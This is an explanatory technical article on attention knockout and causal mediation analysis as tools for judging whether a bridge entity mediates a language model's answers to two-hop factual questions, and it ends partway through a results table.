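# Attention knockout and attribution scores as measures of causal roles in multi-hop factual recall

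## Two-hop questions and the roles an intermediate entity can play

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next in a text. It also learns facts from the large amounts of text it is trained on, so it will normally continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris". A two-hop question requires chaining two facts, and a multi-hop question two or more. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". A person would first recall that John Lennon performed Imagine, and then that his spouse was Yoko Ono. A language model can produce "Yoko Ono" as its next words, and the output alone doesn't show whether information about John Lennon contributed to that answer.

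Imagine is the subject of this question, the entity that the prompt names and the chain starts from. John Lennon is the bridge entity, which is the answer to the first hop and the starting point of the second. Yoko Ono is the answer. Papers use different terms for these roles. Biran and colleagues call the subject the source entity and the answer the target entity. They write the two facts as triplets, (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono), so the bridge entity ends the first triplet and begins the second.

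In latent two-hop reasoning, one way of getting from subject to answer, the model recalls the bridge entity internally and then uses what it has stored about that entity, without writing down either step. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of multi-step reasoning by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), contrasts this with explicit reasoning, in which the model writes out the intermediate steps. Latent reasoning also differs from combining facts supplied in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested that ability with seven short sentences: three giving birth years, three stating that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat the 33.3% accuracy of guessing. The task does not depend on recalling facts from training, so the result does not carry over directly to Imagine and Yoko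 Ono, but it is a reason not to assume that models can easily make two-step inferences.

A model can also reach the right answer by a shortcut, a route from subject to answer that does not use the bridge entity. Text about Imagine presumably mentions Yoko Ono fairly often, and a model might have learned that association without working out who performed the song. Biran and colleagues tried to screen out such cases by shortening the prompt. If a model still completes "The spouse of the performer is" with "Yoko Ono", the answer probably reflects her popularity as an entity. If it completes "The spouse of Imagine is" the same way, it is probably relying on a correlation between the song and the person. For LLaMA 2 7B, this screen reduced 82,020 questions to 70,625. The screen would miss a model that had memorised the answer to the full phrase, because that model would fail on both shortened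 prompts. A single prediction may also draw on several routes at once, as Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*

The difference has practical consequences, most plainly for knowledge editing, which changes a stored fact by adjusting the network's weights. If an engineer edits a model so that Paul McCartney becomes the performer of Imagine, a model that composes the two facts should now output the name of McCartney's spouse, but a model with a direct link from Imagine to Yoko Ono will still output "Yoko Ono". Pan and colleagues describe research that traced failed edits to neurons encoding such a link. The difference also affects generalisation, because a model that composes can answer a question whose two facts never appeared together in its training text, while one that relies on memorised pairings can answer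 only if the pairing appeared there. It matters for monitoring too, since someone who supervises a model by reading its written reasoning cannot see steps the model did not write down. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list both editing and monitoring among the safety uses of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of neural networks.

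### What happens inside a transformer

The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer breaks its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token's position has its own vector, a list of numbers whose length can range from several hundred in a small model to tens of thousands in a large one. At first the vector encodes little more than the token itself. It then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in LLaMA 2 7B and 80 in LLaMA 3 70B.

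Every layer computes an update for each position and adds it to the vector already there. At any depth, the vector at a position is therefore the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. A layer's contribution persists until a later layer cancels it, so an analyst can ask how much each contribution to the final vector added to the answer.

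A layer has two parts. One consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, slightly simplified, a head does the following:

1. For every position j it computes a value vector from the current vector x_j, namely v_j = W_V x_j, where W_V is a matrix learned in training.
2. For a receiving position i it forms a weighted average of those values, r_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j. The weights a_ij are never negative and sum to 1, and they depend on how well position i and position j match under two further learned matrices.
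3. It multiplies the average by another learned matrix and adds the result, W_O r_i, to the vector at position i.

In these models, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The other part of the layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the vector at each position without access to any other. Attention is therefore the only operation that moves information between positions, and *Sightline* (2026) builds its theory of data flow on this fact. The paper notes an exception in hybrid models, where state-space layers also move information along the text.

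After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The probability of token t is exp(z_t) divided by the sum of exp(z_u) over all tokens u, where z_t is the logit of t. For an answer that spans several tokens, such as a full name, researchers commonly score only the first token.

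The effect of an intervention can look quite different in logits than in probabilities. Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens. If the correct token leads by 6 logits, its probability is about 99.8%, and an intervention that reduces that lead by 2 logits lowers the probability to 98.2%. If the correct token leads by only 2 logits, the same reduction lowers its probability from 88% to 50%. Measures of causal role differ in which scale they use, and results on one scale do not translate simply into results on the other.

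The prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" has a position for "performer", one or more for "Imagine" and one for "is", but none for John Lennon, so any representation of him must be in a vector at another word's position. Each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the network cannot work out the performer before the last token of "Imagine". Biran and colleagues single out that position and the last position of the prompt as being of special interest. Where the bridge entity is represented depends on word order. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of a trained model in which the relations follow the subject, the bridge entity becomes decodable at the position of the first relation.

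The vector at "Imagine" presumably also encodes that Imagine is a song, when it came out and which album it is on. Elhage and colleagues explain how one vector can keep such items apart by storing them in different subspaces, or sets of directions. A measure that acts on the whole position affects all of these items together, so it does not directly measure the role of one entity. If cutting off the position removes "Yoko Ono" from the predictions, something stored there mattered, but it could be John Lennon or the song title with its learned link to Yoko Ono. An experimenter could also wrongly conclude that John Lennon played no role, because the network may have already copied the information about him to the last position, where cutting off "Imagine" in the later layers does not remove it.

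### Total, direct and mediated effects

Asking whether John Lennon helped to cause the answer means asking what would have happened without him. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this counterfactual idea of causation to David Hume and David Lewis and observes that interpretability researchers mostly take it for granted. The standard vocabulary for causes that act through something else comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, which dates from 2001, describes a drug that can cause headaches as a side effect. Patients with a headache take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore acts on recovery both directly and through aspirin. Aspirin is a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts on its effect.

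For a two-hop question, let S be the subject signal, with S = 1 when the prompt names Imagine and S = 0 when it names some other song by another performer. Let B be the bridge signal, the strength with which the network represents John Lennon, and let A be the score of "Yoko Ono". Write B(s) for the value that B takes by itself when S = s, and A(s, b) for the score when the direct route from the subject carries s and the bridge signal has the value b. Pearl's definitions then become:

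- Total effect: A(1, B(1)) − A(0, B(0)). Change the song and let everything follow.
- Direct effect: A(1, B(0)) − A(0, B(0)). Name Imagine, but hold the bridge signal at the value it had for the other song.
- Mediated effect: A(0, B(1)) − A(0, B(0)). Keep the other song, but give the bridge signal the value that Imagine would have produced.

Pearl calls the last two the natural direct effect and the natural indirect effect, because the mediator keeps a value it would naturally have taken. For a controlled direct effect, by contrast, the experimenter fixes the mediator at any chosen level. The natural and controlled direct effects can differ. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only if treated, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. If aspirin is held at its untreated level of zero, the drug does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin is held at some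 positive level, the drug works, so the controlled direct effect is not zero. The natural indirect effect is also zero, since aspirin without the drug does not help this patient. The total effect is nonetheless a full recovery, because the direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total when two causes work only in combination.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this scheme to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. Given the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned a probability of about 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To find the mediated effect of one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set that neuron to the value it would have had for "man". Pearl's medical setting does not allow this kind of experiment because nobody can observe the same patient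 both treated and untreated, but an experimenter can run a network on the same prompt as often as needed, changing one internal value each time. The direct and mediated effects nearly added up to the total effect, which Vig and colleagues found surprising in a system so far from linear.

Unlike a neuron, which is a definite object, "the representation of John Lennon" is a hypothesis about where and how the network stores something. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes mediation analysis as a special case of a more general procedure, in which a small causal model represents the network and each of its variables corresponds to some part of the network's internal state. For two-hop recall, the small model has three variables, S, B and A. The analysis is valid only if the part of the network that the researcher labels B carries the bridge entity and nothing else of importance. If that part also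 carries the song title, an experiment on B will mix the direct and mediated effects, even if the researcher applies the formulas correctly.

### Necessity, sufficiency and causal roles

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to replacing internal vectors with those from another run, distinguish removing a signal from inserting it in terms of necessity and sufficiency. Spoiling part of a working run tests whether that part is necessary for the behaviour, while restoring it in a run that otherwise fails tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. In the notation above, removal lowers the score by A(1, B(1)) − A(1, B(0)), which is the total effect minus the direct effect, and insertion raises it by the mediated effect.

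Removing a signal and inserting it can give different results, depending on whether the answer needs both signals or only one. If it needs both, as with Pearl's patient, removing either one destroys the answer, and inserting just one has no effect. If either signal is enough, the answer survives the removal of one and can be restored by inserting one. Heimersheim and Nanda compare these cases to AND and OR gates, and say that both structures can occur in real transformers.

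Sufficiency is also easier to show for interventions later in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring that neuron alone restores the completion, because its value already reflects the earlier computation. Similarly, restoring the final vector at the last position would restore the answer "Yoko Ono" in any model, but would not show what role John Lennon played in producing it.

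The bridge entity is a mediator if some of the subject's influence on the answer passes through it, and a by-product if the network computes it but it has no influence on the answer. For example, a network given "the performer of Imagine" might well represent the performer simply because the next words of ordinary text so often concern him, and still produce "Yoko Ono" by another route. A backup path is a second route that produces the same answer when the first is removed. The same route from Imagine to Yoko Ono can be both a shortcut and a backup path, because "shortcut" describes where a route runs and "backup path" describes what it does.

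Showing that the subject affects the bridge entity and that the bridge entity affects the answer is not enough to establish the bridge entity as a mediator. In an example Mueller credits to the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but it would be odd to say that the boulder saved the hiker's life, since there would have been no danger without it. The equations B = S and A = B + (1 − S) have the same structure. B depends entirely on S, and when S = 1, setting B to 0 lowers A from 1 to 0, but A equals 1 whether S is 1 or 0. Such dependence is guaranteed to pass along the chain only under further conditions, for example when every path from the subject to the answer runs through the bridge entity and the subject can bring about every value of the bridge entity. Mueller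 expects few such bottlenecks among single neurons or attention heads.

### Four small models

Four toy systems illustrate the roles. In each, S = 1 in the intact run, B = S, and A = 1, so they are indistinguishable from the outside. They differ only in how A depends on S and B.

In the chain model, A = B, and the subject affects the answer only through John Lennon, as in pure latent two-hop reasoning. In the by-product model, A = S, and the network represents John Lennon, but the answer comes from a shortcut. In the either-route model, A = min(1, B + S), so either signal alone is enough and adding the other has no effect. In the shared model, A = 0.5B + 0.5S, and each route supplies half of the score.

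If an experimenter sets B to 0 and leaves everything else alone, A falls from 1 to 0 in the chain model and to 0.5 in the shared model. A stays at 1 in the by-product model, because B does not appear in the equation, and in the either-route model, because min(1, 0 + 1) is 1. A drop of zero therefore cannot distinguish the by-product model from the either-route model. B, which represents John Lennon, may have had no influence on the answer, or it may have been enough to produce the answer even though the shortcut can also produce it without B. Repeating the experiment on more prompts or with greater precision does not help, because the two models respond identically to this intervention.

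The experimenter can instead distinguish the two models by first blocking the direct route, so that S no longer feeds into A but still sets B to 1. In the by-product model, A falls to 0, and removing B afterwards changes nothing. In the either-route model, A stays at 1 because B still supports it, and removing B then lowers A to 0.

| Model | Equation | Drop in A on removing B | Drop in A on blocking the direct route | Further drop on then removing B |
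|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | A = B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| By-product | A = S | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Either route suffices | A = min(1, B + S) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared | A = 0.5B + 0.5S | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The order of the steps matters. A is 0 in all four models once both routes are cut, so that end state alone reveals nothing about B. The useful measurement is the further drop in A once the direct route is already blocked. In these models it equals the mediated effect as defined above, because blocking the direct route is equivalent to setting S = 0 on that route. The chain and the either-route model both give a further drop of 1, so identifying all four models also requires the drop from the single removal.

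The either-route equation also covers both overdetermination and preemption, which philosophers of causation distinguish. In another example Mueller takes from Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks strike together, either would have been enough, and the shattering is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, it preempts Billy's, which was only a backup. A network with a backup route might compute A = B + S(1 − B), where the shortcut contributes only to the extent that the bridge signal is missing. For signals of 0 or 1, this formula gives the same values as min(1, B + S), so an experiment that only switches the two signals on and off and records the answer cannot tell the two formulas apart. In 2024, Mueller cited cases of preemption in language models but considered simultaneous overdetermination not yet attested in large ones.

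An average drop of 0.5 over a thousand questions is also ambiguous. All the questions might follow the shared model, which predicts a drop of 0.5 for each one. Or half might follow the chain and half the by-product model, in which case no single question would show a drop of 0.5. The distribution of drops over individual questions can distinguish these cases.

All of this assumes that the experimenter can intervene on B and the direct route separately, which is hard to do in a transformer. At the position of "Imagine", the song title and the recalled performer may share one vector and then travel to the last position through the same attention heads. Blocking that attention before either signal arrives sets both to zero at the last position, and the answer's score falls by 1 in all four models.

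## Attention knockout: the operation and its assumptions

Only attention moves information between positions, so an experimenter can stop the last position from attending to "Imagine" and see whether the model still produces "Yoko Ono". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced this test, called attention knockout, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They took the idea partly from genetics, where researchers disable a gene to find out what it does. Their experiments tested single facts, with prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should continue with "Apple".

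An attention head computes its weights in two stages. It gives each pair of positions a score, s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d + M_ij, where q_i and k_j are vectors that the head computes for the receiving position i and the source position j, and d is the length of those vectors. A softmax then converts the scores into weights, a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im). The term M_ij is the mask. In an ordinary run it is 0 when j is the same as i or earlier, and minus infinity when j is later. Since exp(−∞) is 0, a position gives no weight to the words that follow it. Attention knockout uses the same mask to hide earlier words as well:

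1. Select prompts that the model completes correctly, and record the probability P of the token it predicts.
2. Choose a receiving position i, usually the last, and a set of source positions j, such as the tokens of "Imagine".
3. Pick a layer ℓ. In the k layers centred on ℓ, set M_ij = −∞ for every chosen pair, in all attention heads.
4. Run the prompt again and record the new probability P′ of the same token.
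5. Compute the relative change, (P′ − P) / P.
6. Repeat for every ℓ and average over the prompts.

A drop in probability from 0.50 to 0.20, for example, is a relative change of −60%. Knockout changes neither the prompt nor the network's learned parameters, and the layers after the block process the vectors they receive as usual.

### Single facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

Geva and colleagues took their prompts from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements. They used 1,209 prompts and windows of k = 9 for GPT-2 XL (48 layers), and 1,199 prompts and windows of k = 5 for GPT-J (28 layers). In each prompt, they blocked the last position from attending to the subject positions and, separately, to all the other positions.

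Blocking the subject positions in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the non-subject positions lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. In a further test on GPT-2 XL, the last position could attend to only one of the subject's tokens. The prediction usually stayed intact if that token was the subject's final one, but its probability typically fell by 50% to 100% if it was any other subject token.

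Geva and colleagues combined these results with evidence from decoding internal vectors and proposed that recall happens in three steps. First, early MLPs add facts about the subject to the vector at its last token. By layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, for instance, the vector at "iPod Classic" decodes to words such as "headphone", "Bluetooth" and "Apple". Information about the relation then reaches the last position. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the attribute that completes the prompt.

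To test the role of the MLPs, Geva and colleagues cancelled the updates from ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 XL. The share of subject-related words among the top 50 decoded from the subject's vector fell by about 88%, compared with less than 30% when they cancelled attention updates instead. Their evidence for extraction is that in 68.2% of prompts, the answer was the top-scoring word in the update from at least one attention layer. In the subject's own vector, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average. The knockout results support their account of when the two transfers happen, but their claims about what the vectors contain rely on decoding the vectors into words, which they acknowledge is approximate, especially in early layers.

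The account also fits some models better than others. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) zeroed the entire output of attention or of the MLP at the last subject token over five consecutive layers. Early MLPs contributed most in GPT models, as Geva and colleagues had found, but early attention contributed more in Qwen models. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) found that MLPs played a prominent part in extraction, alongside attention, in the multilingual models XGLM and EuroLLM.

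Attention knockout differs from causal tracing, an earlier method that adds noise to the subject's tokens so that the model loses the answer, then restores one internal vector to its value from the clean run to see whether the answer returns. Geva and colleagues explain that causal tracing finds where the information is, while knockout finds where it moves. Suppose the vector at "Imagine" already holds what the model needs at layer 10, but the last position does not read it until layer 25. Causal tracing would correctly pick out layer 10, and knockout would correctly pick out layer 25.

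### How masking changes the other weights

Because the softmax makes the attention weights sum to 1, hiding one word increases the weight on all the others. Suppose a head at the last position gives a weight of 0.6 to the subject, 0.3 to the relation and 0.1 to the first token of the prompt, and each unit of weight on them adds 5, −2 and 0, respectively, to the answer's logit. The head then contributes 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × (−2) + 0.1 × 0 = 2.4.

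If the experimenter masks the subject before the softmax, the softmax rescales the weights on the relation and the first token from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25. The head's contribution becomes 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × 0 = −1.5. If the experimenter instead sets the subject's weight to zero after the softmax, the other weights stay at 0.3 and 0.1 and the contribution is −0.6.

Masking and zeroing remove the same information. Zeroing the subject's weight lowers the head's contribution to the logit by the 3.0 that the subject supplied. Masking lowers it by 3.9, and the extra 0.9 comes entirely from rescaling, which changes the relation's contribution from −0.6 to −1.5. If this head alone determined the answer's lead over a single competitor, the answer's probability would fall from 92% to 18% under masking and to 35% under zeroing, relative drops of 80% and 61%.

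In general, if the blocked positions had a total weight of a and the remaining ones contributed R, masking changes that contribution to R / (1 − a). This rescaling hardly matters when a is small. It makes the fall in the score larger when R is negative, as in the example, and smaller when R is positive. If the relation had added +2 per unit of weight, the score would have started at 3.6 and fallen to 1.5 under masking and to 0.6 under zeroing. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) compares the two operations for heads that search long texts, and likewise finds that rescaling can reduce or increase the error from deleting tokens. It reduces the error when the remaining tokens have nearly the same average value as the full set.

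Published descriptions do not always make clear which operation the researchers used. Geva and colleagues give the formula with minus infinity but also describe the method as zeroing out the attention between two positions, and Fierro and colleagues describe setting attention scores to zero. Readers comparing effect sizes across papers may need to check the code.

### The first token and unnatural internal states

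Rescaling is greatest when the blocked position had most of the weight. In many transformers, the first token of the prompt receives a large share of the attention whatever that token is, a pattern called an attention sink. Suppose the weights in the example were 0.15 on the subject, 0.05 on the relation and 0.80 on the first token. The head would contribute 0.65. Masking the first token would multiply the other two weights by five and raise the contribution to 3.25, even though the first token contributed nothing. Later layers would then receive a much larger update from this head than usual.

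Geva and colleagues found that blocking the first position substantially lowered the answer's probability, whatever word was there. When they repeated the experiment without blocking that position, the largest drop from blocking the subject went from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, the drop from blocking non-subject positions in layers 5 to 20 went from about 20% to less than 5%. The order of the peaks stayed the same, so blocking the first position mainly changes the size of the effects. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the first token is "The", so a test that blocks all non-subject positions would probably overstate how much the answer depends on "spouse" and "performer".

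In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) found the same bias in GPT-2 and in nearly all the Llama 3 and Mistral models they tested. They did not find it in Mamba models, which pass information between tokens through state-space layers instead of softmax attention. This is consistent with rescaling causing part of the bias, although Mamba also differs from transformers in other ways.

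The first token is an example of a more general problem. In ordinary text the last position can always attend to every earlier word, so a network with some of that attention blocked may produce internal vectors unlike any it produced in training. The answer may then become less likely because the later layers handle such vectors badly rather than because they lack a fact. Endy and colleagues concede that this could cause any change in probability, but they still take the falls as a sign that specific information is missing because the falls are localised, and a general disturbance would presumably do similar damage at most layers. Blocking an equal number of irrelevant words in the same layers would be a more direct check, particularly if those words normally receive about as much attention as the subject.

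### Positions, entities and indirect routes

A knockout result is about a position, but researchers usually want to draw a conclusion about an entity. If the last position reads both the subject signal and the bridge signal from "Imagine", blocking its attention to "Imagine" at every layer sets both signals to 0 and lowers the answer's score by 1 in all four small models, including the by-product model. The vector at "Imagine" may also carry information about the question, because "spouse" and "performer" come earlier in the prompt.

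The same difficulty affects the positions that supposedly represent the relation. In "Beats Music is owned by", every word after "Music" can attend to the subject and copy information from it, so blocking "owned" may also remove information about Beats Music. Geva and colleagues counted every non-subject word as part of the relation, including "the" and "is". Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, instead marked the informative words by hand, such as "religion" in "The official religion in Thailand is". When they blocked six layers at a time in Llama-3.2-3B, both the subject and the relation mattered in layers 10 to 20, and they did not find the clear sequence that Geva and colleagues had reported. The two studies also used different models, so the narrower definition of the relation may not explain the different results.

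Fierro and colleagues kept the broad definition and still found a different pattern. In XGLM, the non-subject positions mattered most in early layers but remained important until the end. In EuroLLM and mT5, their influence peaked in the early layers and again in the later ones. They concluded that this analysis alone could not determine the path of the relation, and turned to activation patching. In one example, they insert the last position's vector from "The capital of France is" into a run on "The language spoken in Germany is". An output of "Berlin" means the inserted vector carried the relation "capital" but not yet the answer "Paris". They found a range of layers where such outputs were common, which is better evidence than the knockout curves alone that the relation reaches the last position before the model extracts the answer.

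Blocking attention from the last position to the subject also leaves any indirect route open, because the last position can still read information that a word in between has already copied. How much this matters depends on the wording of the prompt. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", only "is" comes after "Imagine", so every route from the subject's last token to the last position is direct. In "Imagine was performed by someone whose spouse is", seven words follow the subject. The network may represent the bridge entity at "performed", and the last position could then read it from there even with attention to "Imagine" blocked.

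Information can also reach the last position before the block begins. Geva and colleagues call this leakage and give it as their reason for blocking several layers at once. They add that they wanted to find connections that remain critical even when some information has leaked.

### The width of the window

Geva and colleagues tried windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. The pattern stayed the same, with relation information arriving in early layers and subject information in later ones, but wider windows produced larger falls. They attribute this to the model having more difficulty processing the prompt as it loses more connections. The size of a reported fall, such as 60%, therefore depends partly on the window size k. The exception was GPT-2 XL with a one-layer window, where blocking the relation positions caused no significant change. They suggest that the model processes relation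 information over several layers, so blocking one layer leaves enough of it intact. A small effect with a narrow window is therefore weak evidence that a connection does not matter.

A wide window, by contrast, makes the location less precise. With k = 9, the windows centred on layers 20 and 24 cover layers 16 to 24 and 20 to 28. They share five layers, so a single important layer among them could produce a fall at both points on the curve. Geva and colleagues label each window by its central layer, while Endy and colleagues use its first layer, so when both use nine-layer windows, the same flow appears four layers earlier in Endy and colleagues' graphs.

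A window with a fixed number of layers also covers a larger share of a smaller network. The original windows cover about 18% or 19% of the layers in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and Fierro and colleagues also set theirs to roughly 18%. In the smallest models that Endy and colleagues tested, nine layers make up 37.5% of the network. Knockout seemed to impair these models far more than larger ones, but with narrower windows their behaviour looked similar. Endy and colleagues therefore recommend smaller windows for smaller models.

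For two-hop questions, the window width can also change the conclusion about causal roles. Suppose the last position receives the subject signal in layers 10 to 14 and the bridge signal in layers 20 to 24. In the either-route model, a five-layer window over either range leaves A at 1 because the other signal is still enough. A 15-layer window covers both ranges and lowers A to 0. The position therefore looks irrelevant with the narrow windows but essential with the wide one. In the chain model, the five-layer window over layers 20 to 24 is enough to lower A to 0. Comparing several widths can therefore reveal routes that substitute for each other if they use different layers, but the curves do not identify which signal travels in which layers.

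### Interpreting a fall in probability

The answer's probability can fall even if the network has not lost information about that answer. The last position may instead have lost information about the language of the prompt or the kind of word that should come next. In the worked example, rescaling lowered the score by strengthening the relation's contribution, which already counted against the answer. Endy and colleagues point out that knockout identifies important connections but does not show what information passes through them.

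Endy and colleagues also report a case in which removing a connection made the answer more likely. When they stopped the last position in Mamba-1 from receiving information from itself over the final nine layers, the probability of the correct token rose to nearly 1, however low it had been. The block could not have given the model a new fact. It may have removed something that lowered the answer's probability, or distorted the computation in a way that happened to raise it, and Endy and colleagues leave the question open. Transformers did not react this way, so the result does not cast direct doubt on the findings for GPT-2, but it shows that a knockout can cause a large change with no obvious connection to the information removed.

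Relative changes also hide differences in scale. A fall from 0.90 to 0.36 and a fall from 0.05 to 0.02 are both −60% and count equally in an average over prompts, but the log-odds of the answer (its lead in logits over all the alternatives combined) falls by about 2.8 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. In their causal-tracing experiments, Fierro and colleagues found that measuring probabilities exaggerated the importance of some tokens relative to others, and they based their main conclusions there on logits. Reporting knockout results on both scales would show whether they depend on this choice.

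Comparing the probability of the answer with those of plausible alternatives helps show what information the block removed. If blocking attention to "Imagine" makes "Yoko Ono" less likely but leaves the probabilities of other musicians' spouses unchanged, the network has probably lost information about this song or its performer. If all the names become less likely and words like "not" or "the" become more likely, the block may only have made the prompt harder to interpret. If the probability of "Yoko Ono" does not fall, the result is also ambiguous, because other components may compensate for the missing information.

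### Variants of the operation

Researchers have changed attention knockout in several ways, each of which weakens a different assumption. In the worked example's row with an average value vector, we assume that a typical subject would add +2 per unit of weight, whereas "Imagine" adds +5.

| Operation | Weight on subject, relation, first token | Contribution to the answer's logit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 2.4 |
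| Mask the subject before the softmax | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | −1.5 |
| Zero the subject's value vector | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Replace the subject's value vector with an average one | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Give all positions equal weight | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.0 |
| Leave only the first token visible | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

Zeroing the subject's value vector has the same effect on the head's output as zeroing its weight after the softmax. Geva and colleagues mention that Mohebbi and colleagues used value zeroing in 2023, and describe its blocking effect as equivalent to that of attention knockout. Both methods remove the same information, but the sizes of their effects can differ, as the table illustrates. Value zeroing avoids the assumption that rescaling is harmless, but the head's output may still be unusual because 60% of its weight now falls on a vector of zeros.

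Using a value vector averaged over many subjects avoids most of this problem, and the fall then measures only the part of the subject's contribution that is specific to that subject. In the example, this part is 1.8 for Imagine. Any subject would have contributed the remaining 1.2, for instance by making a person's name more likely than a verb. This variant therefore relies less on the assumption that every fall reflects lost answer-specific information.

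*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from corrupted inputs, replaces the weights of selected heads with equal weights on all visible positions, so each head outputs a plain average of the values at those positions. This keeps the weights summing to 1 without removing any position. But in the example the subject still receives a third of the weight, so the experiment tests whether the head needs to select particular words, not whether it needs the subject.

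*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) accounts for the attention sink by blocking every token except the first and the current one, which are left visible to keep the model working reasonably normally. In the table, the current token has no weight, so only the first remains. This method relies less on the assumption that the network can handle the blocked state, but it hides the subject and the relation together, so it cannot separate their contributions.

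Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, set the last position's attention weights on chosen tokens to zero in all layers, so they do not have to choose a window. They then convert the MLPs' outputs into logits for particular words and measure how these change. In prompts that asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for three cities in a country or three songs by an artist, the MLPs in the middle and later layers promoted the correct answers less when the last position could not attend to the subject. This measurement is more informative than a fall in the final probability, because it identifies components that use the subject and words that they promote. It still depends on converting intermediate outputs into words, which Yan and Jia warn may be unreliable, particularly in early layers.

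They also calculate what attention adds from a given token without blocking anything. They multiply each value vector by its attention weight, add up the results for the chosen tokens and convert the sum into logits. For the subject in the worked example, this gives 0.6 × 5 = 3.0. The calculation avoids the problem of unnatural states because it uses an ordinary run, but it covers only the immediate contribution and leaves out what later layers do with it.

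Blocking indirect routes requires a broader knockout. In an earlier study of Mamba, described by Endy and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues stopped a token's information from reaching any later token, so that intermediate words could not pass it on. This relaxes the assumption that only direct flow to the last position matters, but it also disturbs more of the computation, which makes unnatural states a more serious concern.

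All of these variants treat the contents of a position as a single unit. Endy and colleagues come closest to dividing it. Each feature in a Mamba layer has its own rate of memory decay, and they grouped the features by that rate. Blocking the slowest-decaying third had nearly the same effect as blocking all the features, and blocking the fastest-decaying third had little or no effect. But these groups reflect how long a feature retains information, so the same group could hold both the song title and John Lennon.

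## What knockout finds on two-hop questions

The experiments described so far blocked attention in prompts that required a single fact. Biran and colleagues did the same with two-hop questions, as part of a larger search for where a model works out each hop. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) later used knockout in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs* to compare questions that a model seems to answer through the bridge entity with those it seems to answer by a shortcut.

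### Where the two entities appear

Biran and colleagues built their questions from Wikidata, choosing bridge entities with many recorded facts, and tested six models. After screening for shortcuts as described earlier, they drew two samples for each model. In the correct sample, the model completed both the two-hop prompt and the first hop alone ("The performer of Imagine is"). In the failed sample, it completed both single facts but not their combination. For LLaMA 2 7B, the correct sample had 388 questions and the failed sample had 351. The correct sample did not require the model to know the second fact, such as who John Lennon's spouse was, so it may include questions where the model could not have given that fact if asked directly.

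To find the bridge entity, they used Patchscopes, a method that uses the model to generate a description of one of its own internal vectors. They wrote a second prompt containing short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by a placeholder. They then replaced the placeholder's vector with the one from the two-hop prompt and had the model continue the text. They tried this at every layer of the second prompt, sampled three continuations each time, and counted a success if any of them named the entity.

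The table gives the share of correctly answered questions on which each method succeeded and the average layer at which it first did so. "Transfer" combines knockout with two read-outs, and the last column covers back-patching, both explained below.

| Model (layers) | Bridge entity at subject's last token | Answer at last position | Transfer between the two | Failed questions corrected by back-patching (subject / last position) |
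|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56%, layer 8.9 | 73%, layer 16.2 | 86%, layer 12.8 | 41% / 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 71%, layer 16.9 | 82%, layer 15.5 | 32% / 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 74%, layer 13.5 | 78%, layer 10.2 | 39% / 47% |
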